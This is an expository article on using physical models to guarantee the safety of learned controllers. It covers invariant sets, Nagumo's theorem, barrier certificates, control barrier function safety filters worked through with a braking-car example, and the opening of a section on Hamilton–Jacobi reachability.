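# Using knowledge of a physical system to constrain learned controllers

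## Plants, learned controllers and sets the state cannot leave

A learned controller is a neural network, or another function fitted to data, that turns measurements into commands for a machine or industrial process. Control engineers call the machine or process the plant. Cars, aircraft, robot arms and power grids are all plants. Engineers can usually write down at least some of the equations that a plant obeys. For example, brakes have a maximum force, and a pendulum gains no energy unless something supplies it. Researchers in control theory, formal verification and machine learning use such facts to work out which states a plant must never enter and which commands would take it there. They then look for ways to guarantee that the controller never issues those commands.

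### Plant, state, input and feedback

The state x of a plant is the set of numbers that describe it at one instant, and the input u is the command that the controller sends. For a car driving straight at a wall, the state consists of the distance d to the wall and the speed v, and the input is an acceleration. A plant model is the set of equations and bounds that describe how the state changes under an input. The equations have the general form dx/dt = f(x, u). The car's model has two equations, dd/dt = −v and dv/dt = u. It also has the bound u ≥ −b, because the brakes can reduce the speed by at most b metres per second each second. The car does not reverse, so v is never negative.

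A feedback controller repeatedly measures the plant's state x, computes an input u = π(x) and sends it to the plant. In a learned controller, the function π is trained either by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network's weights to raise a numerical reward, or by imitating an expert. The plant model can also be partly learned. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) writes the model as the sum of a nominal part, which holds the prior physical knowledge, and a part fitted to measurements. It treats the remaining error as a disturbance with either a known bound or a known probability distribution.

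Because of the feedback, a network's commands have to be judged together with the plant. At 20 m/s, the command "hold this speed" is harmless 100 metres from the wall but disastrous at 39 metres. According to *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026), a safety argument therefore needs *closed-loop* reasoning, which considers the controller and its environment together over time.

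### Why a good average is not enough

Reinforcement learning raises the average reward over many runs, and a common way to add safety is to cap an average cost. Schoellig and colleagues point out that such a cap replaces the strict guarantee with one about average or long-run behaviour. If each collision has a cost of 1 and the cap is 0.001 per run, a controller that hits the wall once in a thousand runs meets the requirement. Their table of methods lists the closed-loop guarantees of model-free reinforcement learning, which uses no knowledge of the dynamics, as "none intrinsic".

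Testing can also miss failures. After a thousand runs without a collision, the true collision rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, and that bound applies only to conditions drawn in the same way as the test conditions. Simulation-based testing scales to complicated nonlinear systems more easily than formal proof, but its conclusions depend strongly on how well the samples cover real operation, as *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) notes. In experiments with learned motion planners, *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) found sampling an inefficient way to uncover rare but critical failures.

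The claim that a car never hits the wall covers infinitely many starting states, so no finite number of runs can test them all. Something has to connect the tested states with the untested ones, and the equations of motion can do this.

### The braking car

The car must keep d ≥ 0. A car one metre from the wall and moving towards it at 20 m/s (72 km/h) satisfies this constraint, but will hit the wall about a twentieth of a second later whatever the controller does. Schoellig and colleagues make the general point that some states satisfy the constraints even though a later violation is already unavoidable.

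Under full braking the car stops after v/b seconds and covers v²/(2b) metres on the way. With b = 5 m/s², a car at 20 m/s needs 4 seconds and 40 metres, while a car at 10 m/s needs only 10 metres. The set of states to stay in is therefore

d ≥ v²/(2b).

From any state in this set, a controller that brakes fully as soon as the two sides are equal stops the car at or before the wall. From any state outside it, no controller can stop the car in time, since none can brake harder than b. For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s with 30 metres left hits the wall at 10 m/s even if it brakes fully the whole way (√(20² − 2·5·30) = 10). This argument uses only two equations and the braking limit b, so it requires no knowledge of the network.

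More detailed models show the same pattern, though without so short a formula. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) use a car on a small race track, with five state variables for its two position coordinates, heading, speed and turn rate. The constraint set keeps the car on the track at between 0.1 and 1.5 m/s, so the car may not stop and has to steer to stay on the track. They computed the safe states numerically on a grid and found that the safe region shrinks inward from the track's edges as speed rises, because a faster car needs more room to slow down or turn away.

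### Constraint sets, invariant sets and kernels

Control theorists have separate names for the sets that the car example brings in.

| Term | Meaning | For the braking car |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint set | The states in which nothing has yet gone wrong | d ≥ 0 |
| Forward invariant set | A set that the plant, under one given controller, never leaves once inside | d ≥ v²/(2b), under a controller that brakes fully at the edge |
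| Controlled invariant set | A set from which some admissible input can always keep the plant inside | d ≥ v²/(2b), and also the smaller set d ≥ v²/b |
| Viability kernel | The largest controlled invariant set within the constraint set | d ≥ v²/(2b) |
| Invariance kernel | The largest part of the constraint set that the plant never leaves, whatever the input | Empty, if the car has an accelerator |

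A plant can have many controlled invariant sets. The set d ≥ v²/b in the table, for example, suits a designer who wants to brake at half strength and keep the rest in reserve. The union of controlled invariant sets is also controlled invariant, because each state in the union can use the same inputs as before, so there is always a largest one. It is called the viability kernel, or the maximal safe set by Wang and colleagues. The name "viability kernel" comes from viability theory, a branch of mathematics dating from 1976 that studies systems whose evolution has to respect constraints on the state, in biology and economics as well as in engineering. The standard treatment is Jean-Pierre Aubin's 1991 book.

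The invariance kernel replaces "some input" with "every input". *Invariance Kernels of Single-Input Planar Nonlinear Systems* (Maggiore, Rawn and Lehn, 2012) studies it for plants with two state variables. The "every input" requirement is right for inputs the controller does not choose, such as wind or road slope, but far too strict for a car's accelerator and brakes. *Lyapunov-Like Descriptions of Strong Forward Invariance for Differential Inclusions* (Goebel, Sanfelice and Teel) treats this stronger property for models that allow a range of velocities at each state, which is one way to represent a bounded disturbance.

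The difference between controlled and forward invariance matters most for learned controllers. Controlled invariance is a property of the plant and means that a safe command exists, but a particular network may not issue it. A designer can prove that the network does, correct the network's output, or limit the form the network can take.

### Three meanings of "invariant"

Physicists use the word "invariant" for a conserved quantity, such as the energy of a pendulum without friction. Computer scientists use it for a property that stays true on every pass through a program loop. In control theory, it describes a set that the state never leaves.

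If a quantity is conserved, the states that share one value of it form a forward invariant set, which the plant never leaves. For the braking car, d − v²/(2b) stays constant while the brakes are fully on, until the car stops, so the edge of the safe set is the path that a fully braking car follows. Most forward invariant sets do not come from a conserved quantity, however. For example, a ball rolling to rest at the bottom of a bowl keeps losing energy but never leaves the bowl.

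The program-loop meaning is closer still. Ghorbal and Sogokon (2020), in *Characterizing Positively Invariant Sets*, describe the inductive invariant of computer science as the analogue of a forward invariant set, and they prove their results by a form of induction over continuous time. A property holds for ever if it meets three conditions:

- It holds at the start.
- Whenever it holds at an instant, it goes on holding for some short time afterwards.
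- Whenever it has held right up to an instant, it holds at that instant too.

Control software runs in a loop and issues one command per pass. At ten passes per second, a car travelling at 20 m/s covers 2 metres between commands. If it coasts at 41 metres because the inequality still holds, it will be at 39 metres on the next pass, one metre past the point where it had to brake. Wang and colleagues warn about this gap between time steps, and designers add a margin to allow for it.

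### Nagumo's theorem

Checking every trajectory directly is impossible because there are infinitely many and each lasts forever. In 1942, Mitio Nagumo found a condition on individual points instead. *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions* (Menner and Lavretsky, 2024) makes the German original available in English. In modern terms, a closed set S is forward invariant under dx/dt = f(x) if and only if, at every point on the boundary of S, the velocity f(x) points into S or along its boundary. Interior points need no check, because a state inside the set must reach the boundary before it can leave.

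The condition becomes a formula when a smooth function h describes the set as all states with h(x) ≥ 0. The gradient ∇h then points inward at the boundary, and the requirement is

∇h(x) · f(x) ≥ 0 wherever h(x) = 0.

The left side is the rate at which h changes along the motion, so the inequality means that h is not falling when it reaches zero. For a plant with inputs, Wang and colleagues state that the set is controlled invariant if and only if, at each boundary point, some admissible u satisfies the inequality. *To Do or Not to Do* (2026) applies the same condition to visuomotor policies, networks that turn camera images into motor commands.

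For the car, the function h = d − v²/(2b) has the rate of change −v − (v/b)u, which is exactly zero under full braking (u = −b) and negative under anything weaker while the car moves. The set passes the test, but full braking is the only acceptable command at its edge. The plain constraint h = d has the rate of change −v, which is negative at any speed above zero and does not depend on the input, so no command can raise it to zero.

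The formula requires the gradient of h to be nonzero on the boundary. Suppose we describe the constraint d ≥ 0 by h = d³, which is non-negative for exactly the same states. The rate of change of h is then −3d²v, which is zero at d = 0, so a car passes the test even when it is driving into the wall at full speed. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) notes that an earlier publication of the main theorem did not state this regularity requirement, although the proof relied on it.

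Corners cause a different difficulty, because one command has to satisfy both of the constraints that meet there. A wall ahead may require hard braking while a lorry close behind requires the opposite. Ghorbal and Sogokon therefore advise care with sets that several inequalities define together.

The theorem also needs the equations to have only one solution from each starting state. Under dx/dt = √|x|, a state at zero can stay there forever or leave along x = t²/4, and the velocity at zero is the same in both cases. Nagumo's first theorem therefore guarantees only that at least one solution stays in the set. To cover every solution, he added a bound on how fast the velocity can change between nearby points, now called a Lipschitz condition. Ordinary neural networks with finite weights satisfy it, but a controller that switches abruptly between two commands may not.

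Motion exactly along the edge of the set leaves no room for error. If the fully braking car's brakes were slightly weaker than the model assumes, the car would leave the set. *Nagumo's Theorem for Dubovitskij-Miljutin Tangent Cones* (2025) gives a strict version of the condition, which rules out such motion and tolerates small disturbances.

### Barrier certificates

Mathematicians rediscovered Nagumo's result several times, among them Jean-Michel Bony and Haïm Brezis around 1970. It reappeared in work on verification in 2004, when Prajna and Jadbabaie, in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, wanted to prove that systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching, such as a car that changes gear, never enter an unsafe region. They used a function B of the state that is zero or negative at every permitted starting state, is positive at every unsafe state,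 and never increases along the motion. B therefore stays at or below zero on any trajectory from a permitted starting state, so the trajectory never reaches an unsafe state.

For the fully braking car with b = 5, the function B = v²/(2b) − d is a barrier certificate. If the car starts at no more than 20 m/s and at least 40 metres from the wall, B starts at zero or below. It is positive beyond the wall and stays constant under full braking. This B is −h from the previous calculation, and Ames and colleagues show that, with this substitution, the conditions for a barrier certificate generally reduce to Nagumo's at the boundary. By their account, researchers in the 2000s seem to have discovered the theorem independently.

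The later work added a method for checking an inequality at infinitely many boundary points, which Nagumo's theorem does not provide. When the equations and the sets are polynomial, a computer can search for a suitable polynomial B, and the procedures of Ghorbal and Sogokon can decide whether a given set is forward invariant. The method also avoids computing the states that the plant can reach, an advantage that *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* stresses. The same paper extends the method to random disturbances, where the certificate gives an upper bound on the probability of reaching the unsafe region. Most neural networks are not polynomials, so verifying a system with a learned controller usually needs other tools. Control barrier functions later extended the inequality from the boundary to the whole set, so it can guide the choice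 of commands everywhere in the set.

### What kinds of physical knowledge go in

The equations of motion come first, but they can be incomplete. The car's model, for example, omits the tyres and suspension, and the bound b accounts for both.

Actuator limits determine how far the safe set lies inside the constraint set. With unlimited braking force, the car could drive right up to the wall at any speed. For systems with limited inputs, *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* (2021) constructs a series of intermediate sets and takes their intersection as a smaller set in which the controller can keep the state.

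An energy balance can replace a calculation of the motion. A car of mass m has kinetic energy ½mv², and its brakes, which exert a force of at most mb, can remove at most mbd of it over a distance d. The car can stop within that distance only if ½mv² ≤ mbd. The mass cancels, which again gives d ≥ v²/(2b).

Sometimes it is enough to know that a plant responds monotonically, meaning that increasing an input never moves the output in more than one direction. Stopping distance, for example, never increases with harder braking or decreases with a higher starting speed, so a check at the highest speed with the weakest brakes covers all the milder cases.

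When parts of a system change at very different speeds, a designer can use a simpler model. Brake pressure builds up in a fraction of a second, while the speed changes over several seconds. The designer can therefore treat the brakes as instantaneous and add a safety margin to cover the delay. At 20 m/s, a delay of 0.2 seconds requires a margin of 4 metres. Wang and colleagues describe a general form of this simplification. The designer finds a certificate for a reduced model, then carries it over to the full plant with a controller that tracks the reduced model's motion.

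### Six approaches and four disputes

With control barrier functions, a filter sits between the network and the plant. If a command would use up the safety margin too fast, the filter changes it as little as possible. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the largest safe set directly from the equations of motion, and the network can act freely inside it. A simpler method is to keep a trusted manoeuvre, such as a full stop, within reach at all times and switch to it before it becomes unavailable. Researchers from program verification derive a control envelope, which specifies every safe input for each state, and prove that the network obeys it. Others train a certificate together with the controller and use a solver to check the certificate's inequalities for every state in a region. Some designers give the controller a mathematical form that guarantees the required property whatever weights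 training produces.

Proponents and critics of these approaches disagree on four points. It is unclear whether physical structure reduces the computation needed for verification enough to make it practical for large networks and for plants with many state variables. Every proof depends on the plant model, and opinions differ on how much of a guarantee still holds when the real brakes are weaker than the modelled ones. Safe sets reduce performance, since a car that always keeps its full stopping distance arrives later, and researchers dispute how much of that loss is avoidable. They also disagree about what the specification should cover, since a car that never touches the wall in front of it can still brake so hard that the lorry behind runs into it.

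## Correcting commands at run time with control barrier functions

At each time step, a safety filter based on a control barrier function checks the network's command against one inequality derived from the plant model. If the command satisfies the inequality, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with the nearest command that does. Aaron Ames, Paulo Tabuada, Magnus Egerstedt and their colleagues have developed the method since 2014 for cars, walking robots, quadrotors and teams of mobile robots.

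The safety argument for a control barrier function uses the plant model and the safe set, and it requires almost no knowledge of the controller that proposes the commands. An engineer can therefore retrain or replace the network without redoing the proof. The filter changes a command only when it would violate the safety constraint, so it should reduce performance only slightly.

The 2019 survey by Ames and colleagues places control barrier functions in a longer history. Since Leslie Lamport's work in 1977, computer scientists have distinguished safety, meaning that bad things never happen, from liveness, meaning that good things eventually do. Control theorists already had a standard tool for liveness, the Lyapunov function, which is an energy-like quantity that falls along every trajectory until the plant settles. The version for plants with inputs requires only that, at each state, some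 input makes the quantity fall. The control barrier function applies the same idea to safety.

### From the boundary to the whole set

Nagumo's theorem tests the velocity only on the boundary of the safe set. A filter that applied it literally would do nothing until the state reached the boundary. The network could hold 20 m/s up to the 40-metre mark, where the filter would suddenly apply full braking. Invariance control, an older method, uses conditions on the boundary, so its commands jump and can chatter (switch rapidly back and forth). A smoother filter needs a condition that also applies inside the set.

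Wieland and Allgöwer (2007) proposed the first control barrier function in *Constructive Safety using Control Barrier Functions*, extending the barrier certificate to plants with inputs. According to Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, this version kept the certificate's original condition, which in effect requires an input with dh/dt ≥ 0 at every state. Under that condition h never decreases, so the plant can never reduce its margin.

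This is a strict requirement. In the braking car example, h = d − v²/(2b) falls unless the car brakes fully, so a car travelling at 20 m/s one kilometre from the wall would have to brake fully at once and would stop 960 metres short of the wall.

In 2014, Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada relaxed the condition in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control*. They used a function B that grows without limit as the state approaches the boundary, such as B = 1/h, and allowed it to rise at any rate up to γ/B, where γ is a positive constant. For B = 1/h, this means dh/dt ≥ −γh³, so the margin h may shrink quickly when it is large but only slowly when it is small.

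The journal version, Ames, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, added a form that applies directly to h:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h).

Here α is any continuous, strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. In the 2017 paper, Ames and colleagues justify the new form on practical grounds, since unbounded values of B are awkward for embedded computers. The new form also gave smoother commands in their cruise control simulations. It has since become the usual definition, partly because h, unlike B, still has a meaning outside the safe set.

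The simplest choice is α(h) = αh, where α is a constant. The margin h can then shrink by at most a fixed proportion per unit of time. If h starts at 20 metres and α is 0.5 per second, h is still at least about 12.1 metres after one second and 7.4 metres after two, and it never reaches zero.

### The definition and its theorems

Most of the theory assumes control-affine dynamics, in which the input enters linearly:

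dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u.

The rate of change of h then splits into a part that the controller cannot affect and a part that it can. Control theorists write these as L_f h = ∇h · f and L_g h = ∇h · g, so that dh/dt = L_f h + L_g h u. For the car, L_f h = −v and L_g h = −v/b. The function h is a control barrier function on a region D that contains the safe set if, at every state in D, some admissible input u satisfies

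L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −α(h(x)).

If h is a control barrier function whose gradient is nonzero on the boundary of the safe set, then any Lipschitz continuous controller whose commands satisfy the inequality makes the safe set forward invariant. On the boundary, α(h) is zero, so the inequality becomes dh/dt ≥ 0, and Nagumo's theorem implies that the set is forward invariant. This result covers only the time for which a solution exists, so in an unbounded set the state may still diverge to infinity in finite time.

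The converse is true if the safe set is compact (closed and bounded) and the gradient condition holds. In that case, if some controller can keep the state in the set, then h is a control barrier function there for some α. To see why, take such a controller and find, for each r, the fastest rate at which h falls among states with 0 ≤ h ≤ r. This rate is finite because the set is compact, and Nagumo's theorem implies that it is not positive at r = 0. Any suitable α that is at least this rate for every r will work.

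The 2017 paper by Ames and colleagues shows with an example why the set must be bounded. The plant has two states with dx₁/dt = −x₂/2 and dx₂/dt = 1 − x₁³, and the safe set is the region above a parabola, h = x₂ − x₁² ≥ 0. Then dh/dt = x₁h + 1, which equals 1 everywhere on the boundary, so the plant never leaves the set. At any fixed positive h, however, dh/dt decreases without limit as x₁ → −∞, so no function α of h alone can bound it from below.

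The converse guarantees only that some α exists. A designer who fixes a particular α will usually rule out some safe commands.

**Attraction.** Outside the safe set h is negative, so −α(h) is positive and the inequality requires h to rise. If noise or a modelling error pushes the state out, a controller that still satisfies the inequality there brings it back towards the set. Xu and colleagues prove this with a Lyapunov function that is zero inside the set and −h outside it. They also bound how far outside the set a small, persistent disturbance can keep the state, and robust variants of the method build on this bound.

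The barrier condition can bring a system back into its safe set only if the system has some control authority in reserve. With the largest safe set, the car has none. Once d is less than v²/(2b), full braking only keeps h constant, and the car hits the wall. The smaller set d ≥ v²/b, for a car that plans to brake at half strength, leaves braking in reserve. With b = 5 m/s², a car at 20 m/s needs 80 metres to be in this set. Suppose a downhill stretch leaves it at 76 metres, still at 20 m/s, so that h = d − v²/b is −4 metres. With α = 1 per second, the inequality then requires braking at 3 m/s² instead of 2.5, and after one second the shortfall is down to about 1.5 metres.

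These results cover continuous motion, but a walking robot's velocity jumps when its foot strikes the ground. *Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Geometric Hybrid Systems* (Jirwankar, Ochoa and colleagues, 2026) adds corresponding conditions for such jumps. In its example, a pendulum bounces off a wall, and the controller sets the force between impacts and the bounciness at each impact.

### Finding the nearest safe command

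Let k(x) be the command from the nominal controller, which here is the neural network. For a given state, the barrier inequality is linear in u, so it divides the space of commands into an allowed half and a forbidden half. The filter solves

minimise ½‖u − k(x)‖² subject to L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −α(h(x)).

This is a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a quadratic cost and linear constraints, which a computer can solve very quickly.

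With one constraint and no limits on the input, the solution has a formula. Let s be the amount by which the network's command satisfies the inequality:

s = L_f h + L_g h k + α(h).

If s ≥ 0, the command is allowed and u = k. If s is negative, the nearest allowed command lies on the plane that separates the two halves, and the shortest way there is at right angles to the plane, along the vector L_g hᵀ. Write u = k + λL_g hᵀ and choose λ so that the inequality holds with equality. Then s + λ‖L_g h‖² = 0, which gives

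u = k − s L_g hᵀ / ‖L_g h‖².

Xu and colleagues derive this formula for a nominal command of zero and prove that the resulting command is Lipschitz continuous as long as L_g h is never zero. If a network supplies the nominal command instead, it must be Lipschitz continuous too.

Suppose the car is at 60 metres and 20 m/s with b = 5 m/s², and the network outputs an acceleration of 1 m/s². The margin h is 60 − 40 = 20 metres, L_f h is −20 and L_g h is −4. With α = 0.5, s = −20 − 4 + 10 = −14, and the filter sends u = 1 − 14·4/16 = −2.5, so the car brakes at 2.5 m/s².

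Which safe command is "nearest" depends on how the designer weights the plant's inputs when there are several. For a car that can both brake and steer, the designer must decide how many newtons of braking force count the same as one degree of steering.

In the 2014 and 2017 papers, the quadratic program used a second inequality instead of a nominal command. This inequality came from a control Lyapunov function and drove the car towards its cruising speed. The program could violate it, subject to a penalty, but always had to satisfy the barrier inequality. The 2019 survey by Ames and colleagues gives the version with a nominal controller, which suits neural networks because it works regardless of how the command is produced.

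Actuator limits add linear constraints to the program. The solution then has no formula as simple as the one above, and it may not exist if h doesn't account for the limits. The car example doesn't have this problem because its h already includes the braking limit b. Full braking gives dh/dt = 0, which satisfies the inequality at every state in the safe set.

Quadratic programs of this kind take little computation, and by 2017 they were running 200 to 1,000 times per second on a human-sized walking robot and on model cars. Commercial software has since adopted the method. MathWorks' *Enforce Safety Constraints with Control Barrier Functions* documents a component that solves the program at each step. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) describes a known side effect, which is that the filtered plant can come to rest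 short of its goal.

### What α trades

For the car, the barrier inequality is −v − (v/b)u ≥ −αh. Solving for u gives

u ≤ b(αh/v − 1).

The table applies this limit to a car at 20 m/s with b = 5 m/s². The last two columns assume that the network never commands braking, so the filter supplies all of it.

| α (per second) | Limit at 60 metres | Filter starts to brake at | Hardest braking on the way to the wall |
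|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Brake at 2.5 m/s² or more | 80 metres | About 3.7 m/s² |
| 1 | No acceleration | 60 metres | About 4.7 m/s² |
| 2 | Accelerate at up to 5 m/s² | 50 metres | About 5 m/s² |

The safe set is the same in all three rows, and none of the cars hits the wall. A small α makes the filter intervene early and brake gently, which makes the journey slower. With a large α, the filter intervenes later and uses nearly all of the available braking, leaving little margin if the real brakes are weaker than modelled or the filter acts late. As α grows, the point where the filter starts to intervene moves towards 40 metres, and its behaviour approaches that of the abrupt version, which acts only at the edge.

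No theorem selects α. In practice it is a tuning parameter, much like the following distance that a driver sets on a cruise control.

### When the input does not appear in dh/dt

Using the constraint itself, h = d, without the stopping distance does not work here. Its rate of change, −v, does not depend on the input, so the barrier inequality becomes v ≤ αd. At any given state, either every command satisfies it or none does. With α = 1, a car at 20 m/s and 21 metres from the wall satisfies the inequality, so the filter would even let it accelerate, although it needs 40 metres to stop. A little more than a metre later the inequality fails, and no command can restore it at that instant.

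The relative degree of h is the number of times one must differentiate it before the input appears. For h = d it is 2, because d²h/dt² = −u. For the stopping-distance version it is 1 whenever the car is moving. In mechanical systems, position constraints usually have relative degree 2 because forces determine acceleration. The basic theory therefore does not cover most of the constraints on a robot.

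Exponential control barrier functions, introduced in 2016, repair this by building a chain. For relative degree 2, define

ψ₀ = h and ψ₁ = dψ₀/dt + p₁ψ₀,

with a positive constant p₁, and require dψ₁/dt + p₂ψ₁ ≥ 0 with another positive constant p₂. The input appears in dψ₁/dt, so the filter can enforce this requirement. The argument then runs backwards along the chain. The requirement keeps ψ₁ at or above zero. As long as ψ₁ ≥ 0, dh/dt ≥ −p₁h, which is the ordinary barrier condition, and so h stays at or above zero too. The plant has to start with both ψ₀ and ψ₁ non-negative. For a higher relative degree the chain has more links, and the designer can choose the constants with standard methods from linear control.

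The 2019 survey by Ames and colleagues describes a walking robot that has to place its foot on narrow stepping stones. Two control barrier functions keep the swinging foot inside one circle and outside another for the whole step, with the circles chosen so that the foot must land on the stone. Both constraints concern position and have relative degree 2. In simulation, the robot crossed stones spaced at varying distances while both functions stayed non-negative.

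For the car with h = d, the chain gives ψ₁ = p₁d − v and the limit

u ≤ p₁p₂d − (p₁ + p₂)v.

The filter now keeps the car in the set v ≤ p₁d, which has a straight edge instead of the true safe set's curved one. On that edge the required braking is p₁v. At 20 m/s, brakes with b = 5 m/s² can provide this only if p₁ is at most 0.25, so the car has to be at least 80 metres from the wall, twice its stopping distance. With p₁ = 0.5, the set includes a car at 40 metres, but the filter would require it to brake at 10 m/s², twice what its brakes can deliver.

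*Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (2023) covers high-order control barrier functions, which allow a more general function α₁(ψ₀) in place of p₁ψ₀. Choosing α₁(d) = √(2bd) turns ψ₁ ≥ 0 into v ≤ √(2bd), or equivalently d ≥ v²/(2b), so the chain recovers the largest safe set exactly. The square root is infinitely steep at d = 0, so a designer would have to smooth it near the wall. Finding this function also requires knowing the stopping distance beforehand, so the designer must still work out what the brakes can do.

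Taylor, Ong and colleagues (2022) object that extending h in this way changes the safe set in complex ways. They instead propose backstepping, which designs the controller one layer at a time, starting with the variable furthest from the input. *Safety-Critical Control for Autonomous Systems* (Cohen, Molnar and Ames, 2024) is a tutorial on finding the barrier for a reduced model first, with flying, legged and wheeled robots in mind. *Constructive Safety-Critical Control* (Cohen, Cosner and Ames, 2024) shows how to extend a constraint on a plant's output to a full control barrier function when feedback can make the relation between input and output linear.

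### Designing h by hand

In their 2017 paper, Ames and colleagues simulated cruise control for a 1,650 kg car with a target speed of 22 m/s that had to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind a slower car. Their first barrier, h, was the gap minus 1.8 times the car's speed, which has relative degree 1. The car kept its distance but exceeded the acceleration and braking that passengers find comfortable, because neither h nor the program included these actuator limits.

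They then worked out how much the gap could shrink if both vehicles braked as hard as the limits allowed, and built the new barrier from that worst case. With both acceleration and braking capped at a quarter of gravitational acceleration, the car met every constraint in simulation. It started braking earlier and took longer to reach its cruising speed. They also derived a simpler, more conservative formula, which made the car keep a larger gap.

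Their second problem was to keep a car within 0.9 metres of the centre of its lane at 27.7 m/s, with sideways acceleration of at most 0.3 times gravity. If y is the sideways displacement and w its rate of change, the barrier for a car drifting towards positive y is

h = (0.9 − y) − w²/(2a),

where a is the limit on sideways acceleration. This is the braking car again, with the edge of the lane as the wall. Both limits held in a simulation on a curved road.

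Each of these functions required its own physical reasoning, and the 2017 paper lists a general way of finding them as an open problem. *Designing Control Barrier Functions* (2025) still describes systematic design as open, though it lists partial methods, including machine learning, searching over polynomials with sum-of-squares programming, and building functions from a fallback controller. The theorems are therefore most useful when an engineer can work out a stopping distance or a similar quantity, and they offer little help in finding h for a plant with dozens of states.

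### Filters and learned components in practice

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* tests a filter on a large learned controller.

In this 2026 paper, the controllers are vision-language-action (VLA) policies, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The filter reduced the share of episodes with a collision from 65.62 to 27.27 per cent and raised the share in which the robot finished its task safely from 29.35 to 50.43 per cent. Overall task success was 62.93 per cent without the filter and 61.38 per cent with it. This difference was not statistically significant, but the test could not establish that the two rates were equal.

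The filter more than halved the collisions, but the number was still far from the zero that the invariance theorem guarantees. The theorem assumes that the state starts in the safe set, that the filter knows the state and the plant model exactly, and that an admissible safe command always exists. Moving hazards seen through a camera make all of these assumptions harder to satisfy. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) addresses the problem of knowing the state, with a filter for robots that have only an ordinary colour camera.

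*ORN-CBF* (2025) tested the opposite arrangement on hardware, with a conventional nominal controller and a learned barrier function. The nominal controller used model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead, here ten steps of 0.1 seconds. A neural network trained only on synthetic data computed h from a wheeled robot's local view of the obstacles. The robot moved forward at constant speed and could only steer, so it could not stop to avoid a collision. The planner ran 20 times per second and the filter 200 times per second, both on the robot's own computer. Three planners without the learned filter succeeded in 20, 40 and 70 per cent of runs, while two versions of the learned filter both reached 100 per cent.

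*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), which covers the same two filters, gives the number of obstacle layouts as ten. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. In one representative layout, the barrier value dipped slightly below zero at times, possibly because of model error or sensor noise. The invariance guarantee does not apply then. The robot avoided a collision because the designers had enlarged the obstacles by a safety margin.

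A designer also has to decide whether to train the network with the filter in place. *CBF-RL* (2025) compared four ways of training a policy by reinforcement learning in simulation: with a barrier filter on its actions, with a reward for respecting the barrier, with both, and with neither. Policies trained with the filter alone did well with it on but markedly worse without it, probably because the filter had corrected every dangerous command during training, so the policy did not have to learn to avoid them. Policies trained with both the filter and the reward still reached their goal without the filter, although the invariance theorem no longer applies to them once it is removed.

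## Computing the largest safe set from the equations of motion

A barrier function designed by hand may exclude many safe states. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability uses the equations of motion, the actuator limits and the constraint to compute every state from which some sequence of commands can avoid a violation. Claire Tomlin, Ian Mitchell, Jaime Fisac, Somil Bansal and their colleagues have developed the method over roughly the past two decades.

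Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, in *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, compare the two methods on an inverted pendulum, a 2 kg weight on a one-metre rod that a weak motor at the base has to keep upright. The rod must stay within 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees) of vertical and turn no faster than 0.6 radians per second, so the constraint set is a rectangle. Their hand-picked barrier function certifies an ellipse that covers about 19 per cent of this rectangle. A small-angle calculation puts the largest safe set at about half the rectangle, so the barrier rules out roughly six in ten of the states from which the motor could keep the pendulum within its limits.

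### A game against the worst disturbance

Let c(x) be the margin by which a state satisfies the constraint, such as the distance to the wall. Let w be a disturbance, which stands for everything that the controller does not choose, such as wind, road slope or the pilot of another aircraft. Its bounds are part of the plant model. The value function is the smallest margin that will ever occur from state x if the controller does its best and the disturbance does its worst:

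V(x) = max over u, min over w, of the smallest c(x(t)) for t ≥ 0.

This is a game between the controller and the disturbance, which have opposite aims. The usual definition lets the disturbance depend on the controller's present command but not on later ones. This favours the disturbance, so a state that is safe under this definition is also safe against any disturbance chosen with less information.

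The states with V(x) ≥ 0 form the largest controlled invariant set within the constraint set. If V(x) ≥ 0 and the controller follows its best strategy, the margin never becomes negative. At any later state on the trajectory, the smallest remaining margin is at least V(x), because it covers only part of the same future, so the plant stays in the set. Conversely, from every state in any other controlled invariant set within the constraint set, some strategy keeps c non-negative forever, so V is non-negative there too. Wabersich and colleagues state the theorem for plants without disturbances and add that the states with V(x) ≥ ε form a controlled invariant set for any ε ≥ 0, so a designer can keep a buffer of any size.

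### The Hamilton–Jacobi equation

The definition of V ranges over infinitely many trajectories, but V also satisfies an equation at each single state. The Hamiltonian H is the fastest rate at which the controller can make a quantity with gradient p rise against the worst disturbance:

H(x, p) = max over u, min over w, of p · f(x, u, w).

The value function then satisfies

min{ H(x, ∇V(x)), c(x) − V(x) } = 0.

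The second term is never negative, because the smallest margin is taken over a period that includes the present. If the term is positive, the worst moment is in the future, V stays constant along the motion when both players play optimally, and H is zero. If the term is zero, the worst moment is now, and the controller can at least keep V from falling.

This equation can have more than one solution. For example, V = −100 everywhere satisfies it wherever c ≥ −100, because the gradient is zero, but every state would then count as unsafe. Solvers avoid this by computing the value for a finite horizon τ and lengthening the horizon until the value stops changing. They start with V = c at every point of a grid. At each step they add H times a small time step to V, then cap the result at c.

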